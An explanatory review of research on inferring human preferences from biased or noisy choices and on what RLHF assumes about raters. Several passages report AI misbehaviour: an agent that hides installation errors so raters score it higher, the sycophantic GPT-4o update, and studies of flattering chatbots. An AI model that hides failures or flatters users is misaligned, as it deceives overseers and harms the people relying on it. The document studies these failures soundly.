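Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 points to a walker, and a meal at a vegetarian café one step beyond the doughnut shop is worth 10. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/6 = 1 and the meal for 10/7 = 1.43, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for 10/2 = 5, so she gives in to temptation and enters. Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee this change and sophisticated if she does. A sophisticated walker may take a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

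Their learner calculates the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, given the route. In one test, a simulated walker went to a doughnut shop on two trips and to the café on the third, after a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that didn't account for temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have had no reason to take the detour. A learner can detect this kind of bias because it changes with distance, whereas the viewer's bias is constant and produces no comparable pattern.

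Evans and colleagues checked the learner's conclusion by showing the same three trips to 50 people, of whom 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. They describe this as a majority, with a 95 per cent margin of 7 points. For 50 answers the margin should be about 14 points, so the result doesn't show which conclusion most people would draw. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated explanations involving temptation as the most plausible. People who hadn't seen those choices more often explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

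Agreement with human judges also shows only that the learner shares the judges' assumptions. Evans and colleagues say the field needs other ways to evaluate such programs.

*Human irrationality* includes a simulated problem in which a known bias helps the learner. A rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the learner can't tell from her route which one she wants. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

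A wrong model of a person's biases can be worse than no model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that could explain her behaviour only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

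### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. Since any reward function fits any behaviour, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and tried two versions that each added another assumption. In one, the learner knew the person's goals in some of the tasks. In the other, it knew none of the goals, but started with a planner trained to imitate perfect behaviour and then adjusted it.

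The experiment used 12 simulated people moving around mazes. Each maze had 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The learner used a neural network as the planner. It saw behaviour from 8,000 mazes, and in the first version it knew the goals in 7,000 of them. The scores below are the share of the available reward that a program could collect by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged within each group of simulated people.

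| How the learner models the person | Bias only | Noise only | Bias and noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 86% | 9% | 55% | 67% |
| Network, assumes noise without bias | 75% | 91% | 84% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner, knows some goals | 87% | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| Network, learns the planner, starts near perfect | 87% | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 95% | 9% | 56% | 72% |

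Learning the planner gave the best results overall. But for simulated people with a bias and no noise, it did no better than the same network did when it assumed they planned perfectly, and the exact calculation beat both. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy worsened the results more than learning the bias improved them. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planners scored between 86 and 89.

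This was also a mild test of systematic error, because a biased person usually still reached the most valuable square. A learner that identifies that square can do well without understanding the person's route. Unmodelled noise did far more damage than unmodelled bias, but that might not be true for someone who, like the viewer, heads for the wrong square.

When the researchers removed the near-perfect start and let the network learn the planner and the goals together, the score fell to 2.6 per cent. The score was the same for all 12 people, so the inferred goals probably had little to do with their behaviour. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do. It predicted 72 per cent of the moves made in new mazes by the person who planned perfectly, compared with 26 per cent for the exact calculation. The 26 per cent is partly explained by the fact that several moves are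 often equally good in these mazes. The result still supports Christiano's point that a learner can get better at predicting a person without learning more about what that person wants.

### Fitting the noise level

Learning a single number is much easier, such as the λ that measures how closely a person's choices follow utility. Researchers often set λ to 1 for every task. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) instead estimated it by giving people a known goal and recording how well they pursued it.

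Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating λ does more harm than underestimating it. For example, suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that laptop A is 1 point better than laptop B or 1 point worse. A is actually better, but the shopper picks B by mistake. If the learner assumes that λ is 1, it becomes 73 per cent sure that B is better. If it assumes that λ is 5, it becomes more than 99 per cent sure, since a person that accurate would hardly ever make such a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the learner assigns to a mistaken choice under the true goal falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises. If the person never errs, the true goal remains among the best explanations however low the assumed λ is, so a low guess mostly makes the learner more cautious.

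They then simulated people with systematic biases and fitted λ as if the errors were noise. For short-sighted people and people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, this worked better than setting λ to 1, but often much worse than knowing the true bias. For people who were too optimistic or pessimistic, fitting λ didn't help. The best value of λ differed a lot from one goal to another, and when the bias was strong, every goal the learner considered explained the behaviour about equally badly.

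The noise level also affects which questions a program should ask. A demonstration, such as steering a robot through a whole task, is a choice among every possible path, so an accurate person's demonstration reveals a lot about her goal. If her choices are very noisy, her path is close to random, and most random paths reveal little. A program that asks her to compare two paths can pick a pair for which either answer would be informative. In the simulations, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations at low values of λ and less at high values, even when λ was the same for both.

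A program can therefore ask the wrong kind of question if it underestimates λ. In one simulation, people were much more accurate at comparisons than at demonstrations, and a program that used λ = 1 for everything did worse mainly because of the questions it chose.

Ghosal and colleagues tried this on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for the demonstrations were made difficult to use on purpose. Fitting λ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. Seven people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but the pattern matches the simulations.

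Giving someone a known goal reveals only the mistakes she makes in carrying it out. If a program told the viewer to pick films as if excitement and substance mattered equally, she might do it flawlessly. The program would then infer that her judgment is excellent and treat her evening picks as more reliable. The version of Shah and colleagues' learner that is given some of the goals has the same limitation, because somebody has to know what the person really wants in those tasks.

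### Options the person never considered

Some apparent mistakes happen because the person couldn't choose the better option or never noticed it. Imagine that the shopper always picks the best laptop she sees, but A is on a high shelf. She sees only B and C, and picks B. What the program learns depends on which laptops it thinks she considered:

- **A, B and C:** A is the same as B but with a good screen, so the program concludes that she dislikes good screens.
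- **B and C:** It correctly concludes that a good battery is worth more to her than a good screen.
- **Only B:** It learns nothing.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) prove in *I Know What You Meant* that this pattern is general. A robot that overestimates a person's options can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them will, at worst, learn nothing. The proof assumes that people always choose the best option they have. Freedman, Shah and Dragan also studied learners that are wrong about a person's options, and found that the results can be catastrophic, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

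In an example from Jonnavittula and Losey, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. She isn't skilled enough to keep the cup upright and spills some. If the robot assumes she could have made any movement, it concludes that she wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead compares her movement with simpler or slightly altered versions. Most of these spill more, so it infers that she was trying to keep the cup level.

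The robot could instead wait for the user to show what else she can do, but this takes too long because people avoid bad movements when they teach. For example, if λ = 5 and turning the cup over scores 1 point less than tilting it, the chance that she turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

In simulations and a user study, Jonnavittula and Losey's robot inferred people's goals better than existing methods did. The correction works when a person overlooks an option or can't carry it out. It doesn't help with the viewer's mistake, because the viewer sees both films and picks the wrong one.

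### Asking a different kind of question

When choices between options can't reveal a mistake, a learner can sometimes detect it by asking other questions, such as which options people would like to have. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) uses an economic model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person first chooses a menu and later, when she may be tempted, picks something from it.

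In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, u is the value of an option to her before she is tempted, v is how tempting it is, and each maximum runs over the options on the menu:

value of the menu = max(u + v) − max(v)

When the time comes, she picks the option with the highest u + v. We can apply this to the viewer by treating her true utility as u and her judged utility as u + v. The thriller then has u = 1 and v = 2, and the documentary has u = 2 and v = −1.

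| Menu | What she picks | Value of the menu beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary only | documentary | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Thriller only | thriller | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Both films | thriller | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Her pick from the full menu depends only on the sum u + v, so the program could also explain this pick by supposing that she loves thrillers and that nothing tempts her. Milli proves that a learner that ignores temptation can't recover the earlier preferences. But the viewer prefers a menu with only the documentary to one with both films. Someone who feels no temptation would never give up an option without getting something in return, so this preference is evidence that the thriller tempts her.

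A learner can't ask about every menu, because 20 films make more than a million of them. Milli's algorithm learns a person's preferences over menus drawn from n items using a number of comparisons proportional to n² log n, or to n log n if an approximate answer is enough. For 20 films, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,700 comparisons, or about 90 for an approximate answer.

This method works only if the person foresees her own temptation. A viewer who expects to choose sensibly in the evening has no reason to remove the thriller, and neither does one who overrates excitement at all times of day. The method also assumes that what the person wants beforehand is what she really wants, which someone could dispute.

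Another possibility is to let people say that they can't decide. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who judge by several priorities that they can't always weigh against each other. Their example is a choice between saving a thousand strangers from a runaway trolley and saving one's own mother. One of a person's priorities may clearly favour the strangers while another clearly favours the mother. This differs from not caring which of two worthless objects the trolley hits, but a program that requires an answer can't distinguish the two cases.

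Under the exact definition of a reasonable user, someone who picks each of two options half the time must value them equally. But a person with conflicting priorities might pick each half the time without thinking them equally good. Or she might settle every conflict by the same rule, such as always saving family. A program would then infer a much stronger preference than she has.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who dealt with conflict in various ways while the learner assumed that they answered normally. The learner's accuracy fell a lot by some measures and only a little by others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the learner needed considerably fewer questions, even if they didn't say whether they were torn or indifferent. This is because an undecided answer means that the considerations on the two sides are nearly balanced or are all weak.

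Their second result concerns priorities that apply to a whole set of decisions. Someone may want an automated rule to avoid harming one group more than others, so her preference in one case depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even to a learner designed to allow for them. They suggest asking people about their priorities directly. But a stated priority may itself be a misjudgment, and the viewer wouldn't report any conflict if the thriller simply seemed better to her.

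### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

No learner will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct results. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour over several steps. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that, with this method, very small errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examines which errors each standard model tolerates.

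Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any recorded behaviour and any model of the person, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, whatever her goals are, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the learner's squared error about her goals will be more than half the maximum possible.

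The construction changes the person's probabilities only for the exact actions in the record. For instance, she might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 10.37 degrees, but not by 10.36 or 10.38. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave this way.

The optimistic theorem excludes such people. Its main condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the unknown weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. The condition must hold for both the person and the model. Then, on average,

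squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares the person's choice probabilities with those the model predicts for someone with her true goals, averaged over the situations she meets. The theorem also assumes that a learner with the correct model would find a single best answer. Under these conditions, halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

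The guarantee can still be weak, because c may be small. If there is one unknown weight and the options differ by 1 on that feature, the Bradley–Terry model with λ = 1 has curvature p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better option. This is 0.20 when p is 0.73, but 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the weight can be as large as 5, c is about 0.0066 and the limit on the squared error is about 300 times the divergence. A divergence of 0.001 would then allow an error of about 0.55 in the weight.

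The researchers simulated people in three mazes who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards, and others who were still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. In every case, small differences between the person and the learner's model of them led to small errors in the inferred goal. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The learner's estimate of where these players were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers changed its model from a near-perfect pilot to one more like the players.

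Each of these experiments had a single unknown number. The players knew where the landing pad was and were wrong only about how to reach it.

For a viewer who misjudges her own preferences, small errors are also fairly harmless. If her true weights were (1, 2) and she judged films by (1.1, 2), the film that looked best to her in the earlier catalogue would be about 0.002 points worse than the actual best, compared with 0.66 points if she judged by (3, 1). In the (3, 1) case, the divergence between her picks and those of a Bradley–Terry user with her true weights is 0.83 on the choice between the thriller and the documentary, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a small error. The program can't calculate this divergence without knowing her true weights, and if it uses its own estimate of (3, 1) instead, it gets zero.

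## What does learning from human feedback assume about raters?

Companies that train AI assistants have the streaming service's problem with thousands of people at once: they can record what people choose but not what is good for them. Their usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns to score answers in a way that accounts for the raters' picks.
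3. The company trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

### What the reward model needs

The assumption about raters enters in step 2. If a reasonable rater compared the same two answers many times, the better one would win more often, which would be enough to rank them without further assumptions. But a pair often gets only one comparison, so training has to combine evidence from different pairs. It does this by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward model's score in place of utility.

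The formula converts win rates into score differences. An answer that beats another 73 per cent of the time scores 1 point higher, and one that wins 95 per cent of the time scores about 3 points higher. Assuming that raters are reasonable justifies only the order of the scores, but step 3 also depends on the size of the differences if the training maximises the average score.

Fitting the formula can even get the order wrong for a reasonable rater. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to her. B and C take the same approach, but C contains an obvious mistake, so she picks B over C 95 per cent of the time. A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. She picks it over B 55 per cent of the time and over C 60 per cent. If she compares every pair equally often, the reward model ends up with these scores:

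| Answer | True utility | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 57.5% | 1.06 |
| B | 2 | 70% | 1.43 |
| C | 1 | 22.5% | 0 |

The rater favours the better answer in every pair, yet the model ranks B above the better answer, A, because B beats C so reliably. This couldn't happen if her accuracy depended only on the difference in utility, through a single curve for every pair. RLHF with the Bradley–Terry formula therefore requires more of raters than favouring the better answer.

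The ranking in the table follows the average win rates, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it always does, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. To see why the result holds, write s(y) for the score of answer y and σ for the Bradley–Terry curve. The fit is best when the wins that the model predicts for each answer match the wins it actually gets:

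Σ σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = Σ P(y over y′)

Both sums run over all the answers y′. The left side rises with s(y), and the right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of answers. So an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

### Many raters, one reward model

A company combines the choices of many raters, and the combined choices may not match those of one reasonable user even if every rater is reasonable. Suppose 60 per cent of people gain 1 point from getting answer A instead of B, and 40 per cent lose 4 points. On average, B is better by 1 point (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1). If each rater always picks the answer that is better for her, A still wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. By the gain formula for pairs, the expected utility gain is (2 × 0.4 − 1) × 1 = −0.2, so learning from these comparisons lowers average utility even though every rater chose correctly for herself.

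This counts the pool's true utility as the average of its members' utilities, which assumes that we can compare one person's gains with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but leaves poorer students without information they badly need.

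The votes alone don't contain enough information to correct this. If the 40 per cent lost 1 point instead of 4, A would be better on average by 0.2 points, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it has.

The reward model can be more accurate when raters make mistakes. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with λ = 1, those who gain 1 point from A pick it 73 per cent of the time, and those who lose 4 points pick it 2 per cent of the time. A then wins only 45 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. This happens because raters with less at stake make more mistakes, so their votes partly cancel each other out.

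But noise doesn't always do this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a pool of such noisy raters in which 70 per cent gain 1 point from an answer and the other 30 per cent lose more. The majority's votes alone give that answer 0.7 × 0.73, or 51 per cent of the comparisons, so it wins however much the minority loses. If they lose 100 points each, the reward model gives the higher score to an answer that is worse by 29.3 points on average.

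Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that each rater contributes to an answer's Borda count its percentile among all the answers, ranked by how good they are for her. Her lowest-ranked answer therefore counts the same whether it is disastrous for her or merely the worst of a good set. This gives no extra weight to people with a great deal at stake, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

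The order is correct if the differences between raters behave like independent random errors from the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, a condition similar to the one from which Manski derived the rank order property. The condition fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about that information vary far more than opinions about other information, such as application deadlines.

The Borda count also depends on which answers the company compares. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, two equally large groups of noisy raters judge three answers. The first answer is worth 6 points to one group and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth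 4 to both. The second is best on average. If the third answer's share of the data rises from 2 to 4 per cent while the raters' preferences stay the same, the trained assistant switches from favouring the second answer to favouring the first.

#### Finding the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Differences between raters are one example, and the instructions given to raters are another. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters compared half the pairs of answers on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the instruction for each pair as input.

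The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a harmful answer with a safe one.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
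| Both, range of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Raters with different instructions disagree about a helpful but harmful answer, so its range is wide. The researchers then judged each answer by nearly the lowest score in its range, which cut the share of harmful choices roughly in half. When they used the average of each range instead, the model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the standard model did.

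#### The sign estimator

The standard way to fit a reward model penalises a wrong prediction more if the model gave it a higher probability. Aouad and colleagues instead apply Manski's maximum score estimator to pairs, which counts only whether each prediction was wrong. They prove that its error shrinks at the same cube-root rate.

One assumption is that people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who values an answer 2 points more than average, someone else values it 2 points less. In any pair, the answer that is better on average then wins more than half of the comparisons, so the pool acts like a reasonable user on pairs. The standard fit can still go wrong with such a pool. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit weights each rater by the average variance of her picks, so people with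 firm preferences have less influence than people who are nearly indifferent. For example, a rater who typically splits 73 to 27 counts about ten times as much as one who splits 98 to 2.

In the experiment, a language model simulated 200 people, using summaries of real Americans' survey responses. It estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer over the other in each of 43,834 pairs. The researchers generated comparisons from these estimates and measured the angle between the learned weights and the true average. With about 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced this angle from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent.

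If the pairs had differed in every direction equally often, an angle of 63 degrees would have meant disagreement on 35 per cent of them. The actual figure was much lower, so most of the pairs must have differed in ways that the standard method already judged correctly. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it. But it wouldn't help in the 60/40 example, where opinions are lopsided and the worse answer wins the majority. There, a company would need more information than the votes, such as how much each rater cares. Shirali and colleagues show that even two comparisons from each rater allow an approximate correction.

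### Raters who lack information

A rater can know what she wants and still pick the worse option because she is wrong about the facts. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short clips of a robot and have to guess what it will do next. In their example, the robot is looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the treasure, and the other shows it moving to the left edge. Someone who wrongly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the second clip. A learner that assumes she understands the grid will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

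Marklund and Van Roy suppose instead that she judges a clip by what they call its bootstrapped return:

judged value of a clip = rewards during the clip + value she expects afterwards

The learner estimates both the rater's goals and her expectations from her choices. It can tell them apart because a square with a real reward improves every clip that passes through it, while a square from which she merely expects good things improves only the clips that end there. The learner can then keep her goals and discard her mistaken expectations.

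They tested this on two simulated people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the range between the best and worst squares. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended on the same square, because the expected values then cancel out.

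The method still assumes that people pick the clip they judge better more than half the time. Marklund and Van Roy describe this as perhaps the weakest assumption of its kind that makes learning possible. The assumption is the pairwise form of reasonableness, applied to judged utility instead of true utility. The learner can correct for a rater's mistakes about what happens after a clip, but not for mistakes about what happened during it.

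*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where raters see only part of what an AI system does and score what they believe happened. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages.

Suppose the installation works 60 per cent of the time whether or not the agent hides errors. A working installation is worth 1 point to the user, a visible failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because she then relies on broken software. On average, an agent that shows errors is worth 0.6 points to her, and one that hides them is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But a rater who takes a clean log as proof of success sees no difference between the agents when the open one's installation works, and prefers the secretive one when it fails. If she picks at random when they look the same, she chooses the secretive agent in 70 per cent of comparisons.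 Adding more raters would not help, because they would all see the same clean log.

Lang and colleagues prove that when standard RLHF leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy must make its results look better than they are, as this agent does, or sacrifice results to make its good work more visible, or both. An agent that fills its report with needless detail to reassure the rater is doing the second. If the learner knows what raters can see and how they interpret it, it can correct for some of this. But sometimes goals that call for different behaviour would produce identical feedback, and then the learner couldn't tell which goal the raters have even if it knew their beliefs perfectly.

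### When people approve of an answer that is bad for them

People can also approve of an answer that does them no good, even when they see all of it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

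In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably added to the shift toward flattery. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used memory of earlier conversations, and gives no figures for the effect of each change.

Before the launch, OpenAI had a small group of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' verdict. Such a test can't detect a systematic misjudgment that is also in the training data. Users who reward flattery in their feedback will also prefer the more flattering model in a trial.

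#### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both approval and effects in two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The table shows how the flattered group differed from the other on scales from 1 to 7.

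| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Each person used only one version, so the ratings don't show how often people would pick the flattering answer when shown both. But a reward model trained on ratings like these would tend to favour flattery.

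Calling the flattering answers worse is also a judgment. For the imagined conflicts, it relies on the view of the online community that judged the original cases. For participants' own conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships suffered.

The same researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 cases where the online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51 per cent of the time on average. Training on human approval would produce this pattern, though the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and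 report that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

#### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

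They then used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The results were more varied when there were signs that harm had actually happened:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Risk of any of the three kinds | above average |
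| User had adopted false beliefs | above average |
| User had made a value judgment that wasn't really hers | well below average |
| User had acted against her own values | well below average |

People seem to give bad ratings once they realise that something has gone wrong. Someone persuaded of a conspiracy theory doesn't know she is mistaken, so she approves of the conversation that persuaded her, whereas someone who regrets sending her partner a message written by the assistant knows that something went wrong. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, though, because the classifier used expressions of regret as evidence that these harms had occurred.

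The study can't show that people prefer the harmful answers to better ones, because users rated whole conversations without seeing an alternative, and those who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. A user in distress may have welcomed the support despite the bad advice. But if users had noticed and disliked these risks, they should have given these conversations lower ratings, and they gave higher ones.

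### Does it work well enough anyway?

The defence of human feedback starts with how weak the reasonableness assumption is. Raters only have to be right more often than not, and many bad answers are obviously bad. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down a useful signal, because it usually means something went wrong. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, even the standard reward model agreed with the average person on about 87 per cent of pairs.

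Reward models can also be better than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so the reward model didn't discourage them, but it also didn't encourage them as the users' ratings might have.

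Training can also help users when raters are moderately biased. Suppose answers differ only in accuracy and flattery, with true weights of 1 and −0.5, but raters judge them with weights of 1 and 0.5. Like the film viewer, they still rank most pairs correctly (about 70 per cent, if the pairs differ in every direction equally often), so training on their picks raises expected utility. The assistant becomes more flattering, but the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm.

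As assistants improve, raters with the same bias can go from being mostly right to being mostly wrong. Once nearly all the answers are accurate, they differ mainly in flattery, and raters then pick the worse one most of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest something similar as one possible reason why risky conversations became more common in their rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would give feedback about them, and other kinds of conversation would make up more of the data.

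The defence is therefore strongest for tasks such as coding, where a rater can run the program to see whether it works, and weakest for personal advice, where the user may never learn how a better answer would have helped. Sharma and colleagues also found most of the risk in personal advice.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that better preference data would not solve the underlying problem. In their view, people derive their preferences from their values, and a ranking of options loses much of what those values mean. Two people may prefer the same answer, one because it is kind and the other because it is honest, and then disagree about the next case. Some values may also have no common scale, so no utility function could represent them.

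One proposal is that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects could negotiate and agree on. A good doctor or teacher doesn't simply do what the patient or pupil would rank highest. An assistant that flatters its users fails by such a standard, even if they all like it. People who want different things may still be able to agree on how an assistant should behave, so there would also be less need to average their utilities.

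One difficulty is deciding who writes the standards. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own judgment, even if well meant. A standard could include respect for this process, but people would disagree about when an assistant should defer to a user and when to object.

The assumption about raters still applies when they judge answers against a standard instead of reporting what they would enjoy, as they do when a company asks them which answer is less harmful. We can then read u* as a measure of how well an answer meets the standard, and ask whether raters pick the better answer more often than not. They can still misread the standard or overlook a hidden fault, and two raters who interpret the standard differently introduce hidden context into the data.

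Training in 2026 mixes the two approaches. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central, but companies often add artificial training data generated from written specifications or constitutions, which describe how the assistant should behave. OpenAI described a similar mixture in 2025, with rewards based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its specification and liked by users. The weights given to these signals affect how the model behaves, and the GPT-4o update showed how changing them can go wrong.

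After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later gives people time to find out that advice was bad, but it won't help when they never discover that something they believe is false.
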